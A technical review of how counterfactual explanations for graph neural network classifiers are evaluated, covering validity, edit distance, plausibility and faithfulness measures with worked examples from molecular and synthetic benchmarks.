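*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) presents DR-CFGNN, which trains a generator once and then uses the classifier to check every candidate counterfactual. To train the generator, it hides some edges of each training graph, and an encoder and decoder learn to predict them from the remaining edges and the graph's class. This training doesn't use the classifier, so the classifier can be a true black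 box. To explain a graph, DR-CFGNN deletes edges that supported the original label and uses the decoder, given the target label, to predict which missing edges are likely. It then tries combinations of these deletions and additions and keeps those that change the classifier's prediction to the target label.

On BBBP, this method found a counterfactual for 79% of the molecules, with about three edits on average, compared with 65% for a search through random edits. Giving the decoder the target label made little difference. It raised validity by four to seven points on three of the four synthetic datasets, but on BBBP validity was slightly higher without the label, at 81%, and on two datasets of sentences the label had no effect.

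The checks also take time. Training on BBBP took only 80 seconds, but generating and testing candidates then took 6 seconds per molecule, compared with a hundredth of a second for CLEAR, which does not check its output. Finding the edges behind the original label took another 55 seconds per molecule with the subgraph explainer that Villia and colleagues chose. On this dataset, the trained model finds more counterfactuals than the random search but takes longer, about 61 seconds per molecule compared with 43.

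## How is it checked that the decision flips and that little has changed?

DR-CFGNN has a validity of 79% on BBBP and CLEAR one of 98% on ogbg-molhiv, but the two figures count different things. Villia and colleagues count a factual graph as a success if at least one of its candidates changes the classifier's label. *CLEAR* averages over everything the explainer generates:

validity = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ 1[ f(G′ᵢⱼ) = y*ᵢ ]

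Here N is the number of factual graphs, M is the number of counterfactuals per factual graph (three in the experiments), and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When M = 1, this is the flip ratio that Hansen and colleagues report.

Prenkaj and colleagues rank the candidates and use a lenient measure for sets, Validity@k, which is 1 for a factual graph if any of its first k candidates flips the decision. They also report GED@k, the average distance from the factual graph over all k candidates. If only one of ten candidates flips the decision, it can therefore be much further from the factual graph than the reported average.

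Two other measures use the classifier's probabilities. Hansen and colleagues report the gain in confidence, p(y*|G′) − p(y*|G). The confidence ratio in *GCFX* divides the probability of the desired label, p, by the highest probability among the other labels, and is capped at 1.5. With two labels the ratio is p/(1 − p), which passes 1 when the label flips and reaches the cap at p = 0.6. The cap stops a few very confident cases from dominating the average, but it also gives a barely convincing counterfactual with p = 0.6 the same score as one with p = 0.99.

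Suppose an explainer generates three candidates for each of two factual graphs. The classifier gives the target label a probability of 0.10 for the first factual graph and 0.40, 0.90 and 0.30 for its candidates. The probability is 0.30 for the second factual graph and 0.55, 0.45 and 0.20 for its candidates.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of all candidates that flip | 0.33 |
| Validity@1 | 0.50 |
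| Validity@3 | 1.00 |
| Mean gain in confidence | 0.27 |
| Mean capped ratio | 0.81 |

These scores can't be converted into one another. A gain of 0.2 flips the decision for a graph that starts at 0.4 but not for one that starts at 0.1. In Hansen and colleagues' results, the nearest training graphs on AIDS have a mean gain of 0.40 and flip 33% of cases, while the guided search on NCI1 has a smaller mean gain of 0.34 but flips every case.

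Figures computed with the same definition can still differ because the classifiers differ. Bechtoldt and Bender ran several explainers on the mutagenicity compounds twice, once with the classifier from each explainer's own paper and once with a shared one. With the shared classifier and everything else unchanged, C2Explainer's flip ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.69 and CF²'s from 0.82 to 0.62.

### Scoring the final graph

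Rounding a soft graph can undo the flip, so Bechtoldt and Bender turn every output into a definite graph before scoring it. They keep the highest entry for each atom and bond type, keep edges above 0.5, then run the classifier again.

Checking for the flip after rounding matters for two of the explainers tested. D4Explainer, which uses a diffusion model, checks for a flip while its edges still have fractional weights. UCExplainer, which learns changes to atoms, edges and bonds together, can return an atom that is several elements at once. If carbon, nitrogen and oxygen have the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the classifier may treat an output of (1, 0, 0.9) as a carbon and an oxygen in the same place. The highest entry is still carbon, so rounding gives back the original atom, and the supposed counterfactual is the same as the original graph. After rounding, UCExplainer flipped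 only 16% of the mutagenicity compounds under the shared classifier.

Both the edges and the node features need to have valid values when the flip is checked. XPlore, the method of De Sanctis and colleagues, applies a threshold to its edges before every call to the classifier, so the classifier never receives a fractional bond. But it also multiplies each node feature by a freely adjustable number. If elements are one-hot encoded, this can change a carbon atom's 1 to 0.7, but it can't change the same atom's 0 for nitrogen to 1. On BBBP, free adjustment raised validity from 39% to 80%, while a version that could only keep or drop each feature stayed at 39%. Some of the additional flips may therefore depend on feature values that no atom has.

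When a decoder draws edges at random, two graphs drawn from the same edge probabilities can receive different labels, so validity and distance have to be measured on the same saved graph.

### Counting the changes

The standard measure of proximity is the graph edit distance. Prado-Romero and colleagues define it as

GED(G, G′) = min Σᵢ ω(pᵢ)

where the minimum runs over all sequences of edits p₁, p₂, … that turn G into G′, and ω(pᵢ) is the cost of one edit. If every edit costs 1, the distance is the smallest number of edits.

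Finding that minimum is hard because we don't know which node of G′ corresponds to which node of G. There can be n! ways to match them, and exact computation is NP-hard. *GCFX* (Hu and Liu) estimates the distance with a trained neural network. The estimate is fast, but it may be less accurate for malformed graphs unlike those in the network's training data. With an equivariant autoencoder, an entry-by-entry comparison gives an upper bound on the edit distance, since a different matching might need fewer edits. For an explanation, this bound is arguably more useful than the exact distance, because it counts the edits that the reader sees.

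Even the unit of distance can vary between implementations. One of Prado-Romero and colleagues' baselines changes a random 5% of the node pairs. That is about 334 pairs in their 116-node brain networks, but their table lists an average distance of 618. The calculation probably counts most changed edges twice, because each edge has two entries in the adjacency matrix.

Five edits are a lot for a molecule with nine bonds but very few for a brain network with 650 edges, so many papers divide the number of edits by the size of the graph. The name of the resulting measure varies between papers, as does whether a low or high value is better. In the survey by Prado-Romero and colleagues, "sparsity" is distance divided by size, and 0 is best. Bechtoldt and Bender use the same word for the share of the graph that stays unchanged, and 1 is best.

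The choice of denominator makes a large difference. *CLEAR* measures adjacency agreement, the share of entries that are the same in both adjacency matrices. Bechtoldt and Bender divide by the number of edges in the factual graph instead:

edge score = max( 1 − |E △ E′| / |E|, 0 )

E △ E′ is the set of edges that appear in only one of the two graphs. A graph with 20 nodes has 190 node pairs. If it has 20 edges, the two measures compare as follows.

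| Change to the graph | Node pairs unchanged | Edge score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 5 edges | 97% | 0.75 |
| Delete 5 edges and add 5 others | 95% | 0.50 |
| Delete all 20 edges | 89% | 0 |
| Change 28 node pairs | 85% | 0 |

Most node pairs had no edge to begin with, and Ma and colleagues explain the high agreement of random deletion the same way. Padding inflates the figure further. If the same graph is stored in a table with room for 50 nodes, the table has 1,225 pairs, and deleting five edges leaves 99.6% of them unchanged.

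The edge score is also the same for all very large changes, because it can't fall below 0. The last two rows of the table get the same score, although one graph has only lost its edges and the other has had more node pairs changed than it had edges. C2Explainer's edge score on the mutagenicity compounds was 0, and its changes equalled 139% of the original edges. With the classifier from C2Explainer's own paper, the changes came to 8%.

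Neither measure detects a change of element. Bechtoldt and Bender therefore add two scores, the share of atoms that keep their type and the share of retained bonds that keep theirs. Replacing one carbon with nitrogen in a molecule of 24 atoms gives an edge score of 1, an atom score of 0.96 and a bond-type score of 1. Counterfactuals are harder to rank by three scores than by one, but keeping the scores separate avoids having to decide how many bond changes equal one change of element. An autoencoder that can add or remove atoms would also need "no atom" as a type.

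None of these measures shows whether an edit was necessary. For synthetic graphs with a planted motif, Villia and colleagues calculate what they call motif proximity, the share of edited edges that touch the motif. An explainer that edits the random tree around the motif gets a low score, even if it makes few edits.

### Distances between vectors

Hansen and colleagues also measure the Euclidean distance between the latent codes of the factual graph and its counterfactual. They see not having to define a distance between graphs as an advantage of latent search. But the scale of the latent distance depends on the autoencoder. A randomly drawn code is on average 15 units from the factual graph's code on AIDS, 8.5 on Mutagenicity and 41 on NCI1, so a distance of 8 is close on NCI1 but about as far as a random draw on Mutagenicity.

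Latent distance can also rank methods in the opposite order from edit distance. On the AIDS dataset, the guided search's result is closer to the factual graph in latent space than the nearest training graph is (7.1 units versus 8.3), but almost twice as far away by edit distance (36 edits versus 19).

Another option is to compare the vectors h and h′ that the classifier computes for the two graphs just before its final layers, using the cosine similarity h·h′ / (‖h‖‖h′‖). This measures how similar the graphs are in the classifier's representation, but it is a poor measure of how many edits separate them, because the readout discards most of the structure and two very different molecules can have similar vectors. A high score also tends to accompany a failure to flip the decision, since an unchanged graph scores 1 and the vector must change for the decision to flip.

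De Sanctis and colleagues avoid the dependence on the classifier by averaging the cosine similarity over ten general-purpose methods for turning graphs into vectors. XPlore tends to make many edits but has high similarity scores, which they take as a sign that its counterfactuals preserve the meaning of the original graph. The high scores may be some evidence of plausibility, but the reader still has to go through the whole list of edits.

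### Edits that come from the decoder

An autoencoder may alter the graph even when the graph's latent code is unchanged. Mask-based explainers don't have this problem, because a mask that changes nothing returns the factual graph exactly.

If the decoder drops four edges from the earlier 20-edge graph and adds three false ones, the reconstruction is seven edits away from the factual graph. The search might then flip the label by restoring one of the dropped edges and adding a new one. The counterfactual graph would still be seven edits away from the factual graph. Only one of those edits would come from the search, but a chemist would look for meaning in all seven.

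The control is to compare three graphs instead of two: the factual graph G, the reconstruction Ĝ and the counterfactual graph G′.

| Comparison | Edits in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| G and Ĝ | 7 | The decoder's errors |
| Ĝ and G′ | 2 | The effect of the search |
| G and G′ | 7 | The explanation that the reader sees |

Subtracting the first distance from the third gives zero here, even though the search changed two node pairs, so the lists of edits have to be compared directly. The classifier also has to be run on all three graphs. If it already assigns Ĝ the target label, the decoder's errors caused the flip and no search was needed.

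A further test would apply the search's edits to the factual graph itself. In the example, the restored edge is already there, so the test would add only the new edge. If the label flips, the result is a counterfactual with one edit instead of seven. If it doesn't, the original flip depended on the decoder's errors.

This control is missing from the main experiments on the three autoencoder methods that decode a new graph (the guided search of Hansen and colleagues, VQ-CFX and CLEAR). VQ-CFX outputs a reconstruction of each input, but Hu and Liu don't score it. CLEAR has no separate reconstruction, so the equivalent test would be to request the factual graph's own label and count the edits in the output.

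GRACIE avoids the problem by returning existing graphs. Bechtoldt and Bender's diffusion method, GDCE-I, avoids it by recording the random choices that lead to the factual graph. Replaying those choices with the original label returns that graph exactly, so every edit results from the change of label. This makes the edits easier to attribute but does not reduce their number. On the mutagenicity compounds, GDCE-I had an edge score of 0.66, compared with 0.68 for a version without the recorded choices.

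### Failures in the averages

An explainer that returns every graph unchanged gets a perfect proximity score without flipping any decisions. In tests by Prado-Romero and colleagues, the search method OBS had an average edit distance of 0 on BBBP but flipped no graphs. In Prenkaj and colleagues' experiments, CLEAR and DyGRACE returned the original graph whenever they couldn't find a counterfactual. As a result, CLEAR had the lowest distance of all the methods on the Bitcoin Alpha network, even though it was among the least successful at changing the class.

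Leaving out the failures removes these zeros but creates another bias. Suppose two explainers receive the same 100 graphs, of which 30 are easy to flip. Explainer A flips the easy graphs with two edits each and another 60 with eight edits each. Explainer B flips only the easy graphs, with three edits each. Both return the input when they fail.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip ratio | 0.90 | 0.30 |
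| Mean edits, all graphs | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Mean edits, successes only | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean edits, graphs that both flip | 2.0 | 3.0 |

A does better on every graph that either method can flip, but B has the lower average whether or not failures are counted. Only the last row compares the methods on graphs that both can flip.

Something similar may be happening in Bechtoldt and Bender's results on proteins. D4Explainer has a higher edge score than GDCE-I (0.83 versus 0.76), but it flips 13% of the graphs, while GDCE-I flips 85%. The edge scores appear to cover only flipped graphs, since D4Explainer has no edge score on a dataset where it flips nothing. Its higher score on proteins could mean that it makes smaller edits, or just that it succeeds on the easiest proteins.

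### Validity against distance

A curve can show validity and proximity together without either bias. For each distance t, it gives the share of all factual graphs that the explainer flips within that distance:

V(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(G′ᵢ) = y*ᵢ and d(Gᵢ, G′ᵢ) ≤ t ]

Returning the input unchanged adds nothing to V, because the label stays the same. Failed attempts count in the denominator at every distance. The curve never falls as the distance grows, and at large distances it reaches the flip ratio. In the example, A reaches 30% at two edits and 90% at eight, while B reaches 30% at three edits and stays there. A's curve is never below B's, which correctly ranks A above B. The coverage that *GCFX* reports is close to one point on such a curve, at a chosen distance.

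At each distance t, Hansen and colleagues divide the number of flips by the number of outputs within that distance, rather than by the number of factual graphs, and they begin the curve only after ten outputs. This ratio estimates how likely a close output is to flip the decision, but not how often the explainer produces a close output. If A and B returned distant graphs when they failed, both would have a ratio of 1 at three edits and at eight, and the curve wouldn't show B's 70 failures at those distances. Histograms next to the curves partly make up for this by showing how many outputs lie in each distance range.

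Two explainers' curves can also cross, with one explainer better when only a few edits are allowed and the other better when many are. The choice between them then depends on how many edits the user is willing to read.

The same plot should include random edits as a baseline, because some classifiers are much easier to flip than others. When Prado-Romero and colleagues changed a random 5% of node pairs, the label flipped for 85% of the BBBP molecules and for none of the brain networks. A validity of 85% on BBBP is therefore impressive only if the explainer reaches it with far fewer edits than random editing does.

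## How is it judged whether a counterfactual graph is plausible?

An explainer can do well on a plot of validity against distance even if its outputs could never exist. For example, if adding a fifth bond to a carbon atom flips the label, that counts as a success at one edit. Plausibility therefore needs its own tests. Researchers use the word for three different requirements: that the graph obeys hard domain rules, such as valence; that it statistically resembles real graphs; or that the change itself is possible, given how the graph's properties depend on one another.

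A graph can meet one requirement for plausibility and fail another. In the grant example from *CLEAR*, a research team with many collaborations and a poor culture breaks no rule and may be common in the data. But if collaboration improves culture, a team could not reach that state just by collaborating more. A newly designed drug can obey valence rules and still look unlike any molecule in the training set.

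### Domain rules

A molecular graph is usually judged plausible if the program RDKit can parse and sanitise it, and Bechtoldt and Bender also use this test. Parsing converts a SMILES string, which describes the molecule as text, into a molecule that the program can work with. Sanitising checks that no atom exceeds its valence and that aromatic rings, such as benzene's, have a consistent arrangement of bonds. The test gives a yes or no for each graph and does not depend on the explainer.

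Whether a molecule passes a valence check depends on its bond types. A carbon with three neighbours is legal with one double bond and two single ones, but not with two double bonds. If an explainer does not output bond types, converting its graph to a molecule requires guessing them, and a wrong guess can make a legal molecule fail. An atom with more neighbours than its valence allows fails under every guess. Running the factual molecules through the same conversion would show how many failures come from the conversion itself.

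This test is easy to pass. When a bond is deleted, RDKit normally fills the gap with hydrogen atoms, which may help explain why the deletion-only explainer CF² produced far more legal molecules than C2Explainer and XPlore. A SMILES string can also describe several separate fragments, so a molecule in three pieces can pass. Connectedness therefore needs its own check, but a disconnected graph can still be plausible, because some real compounds are salts made of separate ions. RDKit also does not test whether a compound would be stable or whether a chemist could make it.

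Other types of graphs have different rules. *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) includes tests on planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. Adding a single edge can break that property. Social and brain networks have few hard rules, so the statistical tests matter more for them.

### Resemblance to real graphs

*D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares counterfactuals with the test graphs on three properties: degree, clustering coefficient and spectrum. A node's degree is its number of neighbours, and its clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined by an edge. The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, or of a rescaled version of it. The Laplacian is D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees and A is the adjacency matrix. The number of zero eigenvalues equals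 the number of separate pieces in the graph.

Three small graphs show what these properties can detect.

| Graph | Degrees | Clustering | Eigenvalues of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of six carbons | all 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 |
| Two separate triangles of carbons | all 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Ring of five carbons and a fluorine | all 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 |

The ring and the two triangles have the same node degrees, but their clustering differs and only the two triangles have a second zero eigenvalue. None of these three properties shows that the fluorine is misplaced, since fluorine normally forms only one bond and so cannot be part of a ring.

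To compare whole collections of graphs, Chen and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

For degrees, x and x′ are the degree histograms of two random counterfactuals, and y and y′ are those of two random test graphs. The similarity k is 1 for identical histograms and falls as the work w needed to turn one into the other increases. Suppose every test graph were the carbon ring and every counterfactual a chain of six carbons. The two end atoms of the chain have degree 1 instead of 2, so a third of the histogram has to move by one degree, and w = 1/3. With k = exp(−w²/2), the similarity between the ring and the chain is 0.946, and MMD² is 0.108. MMD² would be zero if the two collections had the same distribution.

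Chen and colleagues report these distances for BBBP:

| Explainer | Degree | Clustering | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of edges | 0.169 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.039 |
| D4Explainer | 0.053 | 0.000 | 0.033 |

D4Explainer also has the lowest total on NCI1, but on the third dataset, Mutag, an older method called SAExplainer does slightly better (0.138 against 0.142). Most of the difference on BBBP comes from the degrees. Clustering differs little between the methods, because molecules contain few triangles and deleting bonds cannot create any. Clustering is more informative for social and biological networks. Abrate, Preti and Bonchi (2023) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density* that these networks tend to contain many triangles, repeated small motifs and dense modules. Their explainers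 therefore edit brain networks by whole triangles or cliques (groups of nodes that all have edges to one another) instead of single edges.

These statistics can also make an implausible brain network look plausible. Every person's network has the same nodes, one for each brain region, so it matters which regions an edge joins. A degree histogram doesn't record this, so a counterfactual could match the histogram of real networks perfectly while linking regions that rarely act together.

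Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole sets of graphs, so a few broken graphs among many good ones barely change it. As with proximity, an explainer can also score well by returning its input unchanged, so MMD needs to be computed only on successful counterfactuals. The MMD between two random halves of the real data would show how much of a difference is sampling noise.

Prenkaj, Zaradoukas and Kasneci (2025), in *Graph Inverse Style Transfer for Counterfactual Explainability*, use the spectrum to compare individual graphs. Their method, GIST, starts from a known graph Gᵉ that the classifier labels differently and trains a network to move it back towards the factual graph G. Part of the loss is the spectral difference Σ|λᵢ(G) − λᵢ(G*)|, where G* is the counterfactual and the λᵢ are eigenvalues in order of size. The researchers consider this more principled than edit distance, since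 an edit may change the edges without changing the spectrum. But the loss compares the counterfactual with the factual graph rather than with the data, so it measures a kind of proximity and supports plausibility only indirectly. A graph with the same overall structure as a real one is less likely to have broken into disconnected pieces.

Prenkaj and colleagues also prove that if G and Gᵉ are connected, so is any graph whose normalised Laplacian is a weighted average of theirs. The proof assumes that the two Laplacians commute, which is rarely true of two arbitrary graphs. Such an average usually has fractional edge weights, but GIST samples each edge as present or absent, so the resulting graph is disconnected if the only edge between two parts is left out.

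The experimental check of connectedness uses the smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian L, which is zero for every graph and so cannot show whether a graph is connected. The second smallest eigenvalue can, since it is positive only if the graph is connected. On 100 graphs derived from images, the gap between these two eigenvalues stayed between its values for G and Gᵉ, which is better evidence of connectedness.

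### Likelihood and the nearest real example

A generative model can replace these separate statistics with one score. A variational autoencoder's evidence lower bound approximates log p(G), and a very low value suggests a graph unlike the training data. But a high value doesn't always mean that the graph is realistic. If a model gives each of the 276 possible bonds among 24 atoms an independent probability of 0.1, the graph with no bonds is 9²⁵, or about 7 × 10²³, times as likely as any particular graph with 25 bonds, even though no real molecule consists of 24 unbonded atoms. A counterfactual's likelihood should therefore be close to that of real graphs of similar size.

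A simpler score is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest training example. In the census experiment of Pegios and colleagues, the average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.41 between steps 50 and 150 of the ordinary gradient search. Nearly all the labels had flipped by step 50, so the extra steps mainly took the records further from real ones. For graphs, this measure cannot replace the domain rules, because an invalid molecule, such as one with a five-bond carbon, may be a single edit away from a real one.

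### Whether the change could happen

Pegios and colleagues also count how often a counterfactual breaks constraints that the user sets, for instance by altering an attribute such as age, which nobody can change at will. Ma and colleagues test a harder condition, that the changes agree with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations

Vᵢ = Fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

in which each property Vᵢ depends on its direct causes PAᵢ and on hidden influences Uᵢ. For real data, the equations are usually unknown, so CLEAR's causality score checks only one relation per dataset. In the Community graphs, the average degree of the second group has to fall when that of the first group rises, and rise when it falls.

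The published formula joins these two conditions with "or", so every graph satisfies it if it is taken literally. If the first group's degree rises, the condition about a fall does not apply and counts as satisfied. Some methods scored as low as 0.03, so the actual test must have been stricter.

CLEAR's score of 0.65 on Community is easier to judge against the best achievable score, which may be well below 1. In the earlier example, the second group's edge probability rises only from 0.41 to 0.50, which adds about four edges on average. If a generator followed the true equations but redrew the second group's edges at random, the degree would rise only about 77% of the time, because chance would hide the effect in some graphs. Keeping the random draws fixed and changing only the probability would raise that to about 99%. The score also ignores the size of the change, so adding 20 edges counts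 the same as adding four.

Like the count of broken constraints, this test examines the change as well as the resulting graph, but it requires knowing the causal relation beforehand. Because the relations in these datasets are artificial, the results do not show how well CLEAR respects naturally occurring causal relations.

### Does decoding from a latent space make a graph plausible?

Autoencoder methods rely on the decoder to produce graphs that resemble its training data. Hansen and colleagues aim for in-distribution counterfactuals, but the five measures they report cover only how close the counterfactual is to the original graph and whether the classifier's prediction changes, so their experiments don't test this aim. They also acknowledge the main limitation, which is that the resulting graph "may not be reasonable" if the search reaches the decision boundary far from the code of any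 training graph. Training never corrects the decoder's output for such codes.

Gaps can also lie well inside the region the prior covers. A normal prior is one continuous cloud, while real graphs may form separate clusters. Pegios and colleagues illustrate the problem with data points on a curved surface that has a hole in the middle. In a variational autoencoder's latent space, ordinary gradient steps strayed from the data. With a normalising flow, a generative model that can be run exactly in both directions, the paths went through the hole. Their own metric penalised crossing the hole but did not prevent it. These data were points in three dimensions, but graph decoders seem to have gaps too. When Simonovsky and Komodakis trained GraphVAE on larger molecules, most random codes produced invalid ones.

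A code close to the training codes can still decode to an implausible graph if it omits a detail. Suppose a code does not specify which of three ring atoms carries a nitro group, and the three positions are equally common in training. The decoder then minimizes its reconstruction loss by giving each of the three possible bonds a probability of 1/3, which is an average of three real molecules. Keeping only edges with a probability above 0.5 removes all three bonds and leaves the nitro group detached. Sampling the bonds independently gives exactly one bond 44% of the time, none 30%, and two or three 26%.

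Small errors also add up. A molecule of 24 atoms without rings has 23 bonds, and losing any one splits the molecule. If the decoder draws each bond with a probability of 0.97 and adds no others, the molecule stays in one piece only half the time.

CLEAR draws its edges independently, and the examples in *GCFX* fit this account. On two graphs with planted motifs, the classifier assigned CLEAR's counterfactuals high probabilities of having the target label, 0.95 and 0.88. But their costs, 0.14 and 0.19, were about twice those of GCFX, and CLEAR tended to produce sparse or disconnected graphs. On molecules, it produced what *GCFX* calls "nonsensical molecular fragments".

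The clearest valence errors shown in *GCFX* are a fluorine with four bonds and a carbon with six. Both come from GCFExplainer, which edits graphs directly and has no decoder. *GCFX* says CLEAR behaves similarly but names no specific atoms. The examples of GCFX's own counterfactuals were legal molecules. This evidence is a handful of pictures in a paper that presents a competing method. The paper does not report the share of legal molecules across a dataset, so the pictures show that these failures occur but not how often.

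Some methods instead build chemical rules into how they edit a molecule. The original MEG considers only edits that respect valence, although Ma and colleagues removed this restriction for their comparison. MMACE, another explainer for molecules, edits strings in SELFIES, a notation designed so that every string describes a legal molecule. Both methods give a firmer guarantee of chemical legality than a decoder that treats bonds independently, but neither ensures that the result resembles the training data.

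### Why the same autoencoder cannot be the judge

Scoring plausibility with the autoencoder that made the graph is close to circular. A decoder often produces a certain kind of broken graph because it gives such graphs a high probability, and the same probability would then count as evidence that they are plausible. In the nitro example, the autoencoder gives the detached version a probability of 8/27 and each of the three real molecules only 4/27, so it would rate the broken graph as more plausible than any of the real ones.

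GIST's evaluation has a milder form of this problem. Training reduces the spectral difference between the counterfactual and factual graphs, and the evaluation then measures how well their spectra align. Good alignment shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the counterfactual graphs are realistic.

An independent check of plausibility needs information that the explainer did not use. Chemical rules qualify if the explainer was not trained on them. A second generative model can also be used, but it should be trained on different real graphs and have a different design, since two models that both generate each bond independently of the others would make the same mistake. Before anyone relies on the second model, it should give high scores to held-out real graphs and low scores to deliberately damaged ones. It should also score the final graph, after rounding, and take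 into account atom and bond types as well as edges.

### Should a counterfactual have to be plausible?

A counterfactual graph is useful in practice only if the change it proposes is possible. A chemist looking for a safer compound, for example, cannot use a carbon with five bonds. Chen and colleagues also give an example in which CF-GNNExplainer deletes edges around a node in a tree until the classifier's label becomes "cycle", although the result contains no cycle. They attribute this change of label to the graph being unlike the training data and call the explanation unreliable.

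An unrealistic counterfactual can still reveal how the classifier behaves. If an edit changes the prediction to "cycle" without creating a cycle, the classifier evidently does not need a cycle to make that prediction. An explainer restricted to realistic graphs would add a cycle, and a reader might conclude that the classifier relies on one. Someone auditing the classifier would want to see the unrealistic graph, especially if the classifier will later screen computer-generated molecules, many of which may also be unrealistic. Requiring counterfactuals to closely resemble known molecules can also rule out new kinds of molecules, which are often what a drug designer is looking for.

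Requiring plausibility also affects how often an explainer succeeds. *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* reports that larger edits reach the desired property more often, but make the counterfactual less similar to the original graph and, if too large, break the domain rules. An explainer whose counterfactuals must be both similar and plausible will therefore fail on some graphs whose predicted class a less restricted explainer could change.

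It seems better to require plausibility when someone will act on the counterfactual, and to make it optional when the aim is to find faults in the classifier. An explainer could return both the closest graph that flips the label and the closest plausible graph that does. If the first needs one edit and the second needs ten, the classifier is sensitive to something that real graphs rarely contain, and showing only the plausible graph would hide that sensitivity.

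## Does the counterfactual show what the classifier relies on?

A counterfactual graph can flip the label, stay close to the factual graph and look realistic, yet still mislead readers about what the classifier relies on. The autoencoder learned its regularities from the data, not from the classifier, so when it changes one part of a graph, it tends to change whatever usually occurs with that part, whether or not the additional change affects the classifier's output.

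In *CLEAR*'s grant example, the preferred counterfactual improves both the research team's collaboration and its culture. Suppose the classifier ignores culture. A team leader who compares the two graphs concludes that the classifier rewards both changes. An auditor could make a worse mistake and report that the classifier takes diversity into account, because culture in this example includes respect for diversity. A counterfactual that adds collaborations and leaves culture unchanged would have prevented both mistakes, but *CLEAR* treats it as faulty because it violates the causal model.

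Faithfulness is meant to capture this difference. Researchers have proposed several tests of it, and a counterfactual can pass one and fail another.

### What the classifier has learned about the target class

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) uses three methods to turn an image of a handwritten nine into a "seven". The classifier labels all three results as sevens with high confidence. One is almost indistinguishable from the original nine, another looks like an adversarial example, and the third, from REVISE, looks much more like a seven. All three flip the label, so we can't tell from validity which best describes the classifier. REVISE's image looks best, but it depends on REVISE's variational autoencoder as well as on the classifier.

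Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate two requirements. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from p(x|y\*), the true distribution of inputs with the target label. It is faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x|y\*), the distribution that the classifier with weights θ has learned for that label.

An ordinary classifier doesn't output such a distribution, but its scores can define one. If s(x) is the score for the target label before the softmax,

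p_θ(x|y\*) ∝ exp( s(x) )

so an input with a score of 5 is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as one with a score of 3. To draw samples, the method starts from a random input and repeatedly takes a step up the gradient of the score, with some noise:

x_{j+1} = x_j + (ε²/2)·∇s(x_j) + ε·r_j

Here ε is the step size and r_j is fresh normal noise. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples, and implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactual to real examples of the target class. Lower values are better for both.

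The table shows results on a California housing dataset. The first classifier is an ordinary ensemble of neural networks. The second is an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. ECCCo, the method Altmeyer and colleagues propose, searches without an autoencoder and adds a loss term that raises s(x).

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
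|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Plain gradient search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary ensemble | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Plain gradient search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE's autoencoder improves both plausibility and faithfulness with the joint energy models, but with the ordinary ensemble it halves implausibility and barely improves faithfulness. So an autoencoder's counterfactuals seem faithful to the extent that the classifier has learned the same regularities as the autoencoder. The pattern is weaker on handwritten digits, where all the methods have nearly the same unfaithfulness (0.243 to 0.250).

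ECCCo leads partly because its loss raises the same score that is used to generate the samples. On the ordinary ensemble, it gives the most faithful and the least plausible results. Altmeyer and colleagues consider this correct, because a classifier that represents a class unrealistically should get unrealistic counterfactuals. They also tried confining ECCCo's search to the main directions of variation in the data. This usually did no harm, but it made the counterfactuals less faithful for the simplest digit classifier. They say this is because such classifiers are sensitive to the small variations that the restriction discards. An autoencoder's latent code also discards small variations.

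One difficulty with this definition is that two classifiers can make the same predictions on every input and still have different distributions p_θ. Adding the same amount to all of a classifier's scores for an input doesn't change its predictions. For example, the scores (5, 3) and (105, 103) both give the first label a probability of 0.88. But p_θ does change if the added amount varies from input to input. Training a joint energy model constrains these amounts, but ordinary training doesn't, so an ordinary classifier's "learned distribution" is partly accidental.

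The definition also fails to rule out the problem in the grant example. If the score ignores culture, p_θ gives every level of culture the same probability, so a counterfactual that improves culture is just as faithful as one that doesn't. The definition applies to the counterfactual alone, but a reader learns from how the counterfactual differs from the original.

The test would need a different sampler for graphs, because small gradient steps produce fractional bonds. A sampler that proposes single edge changes and accepts them based on how they change the score could work. The published evidence for the test comes from tabular and image data.

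### Flips that a second classifier confirms

Another approach is to call a counterfactual faithful if its flip is not adversarial. Bechtoldt and Bender adopt a test for this from Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, where the inputs are images. They train a surrogate classifier f_sur to reproduce the labels that f gives, a process called distillation. If a flip depends only on peculiarities of f's weights, it should not carry over to a network with different ones. The non-adversarial rate is the share of flips that the surrogate confirms:

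NA = N_both / N_flip

N_flip is the number of counterfactuals to which f gives the target label, and N_both is the number to which both classifiers give it. The non-adversarial flip rate divides by all N factual graphs instead:

NAFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(G′ᵢ) = y\*ᵢ and f_sur(G′ᵢ) = y\*ᵢ ]

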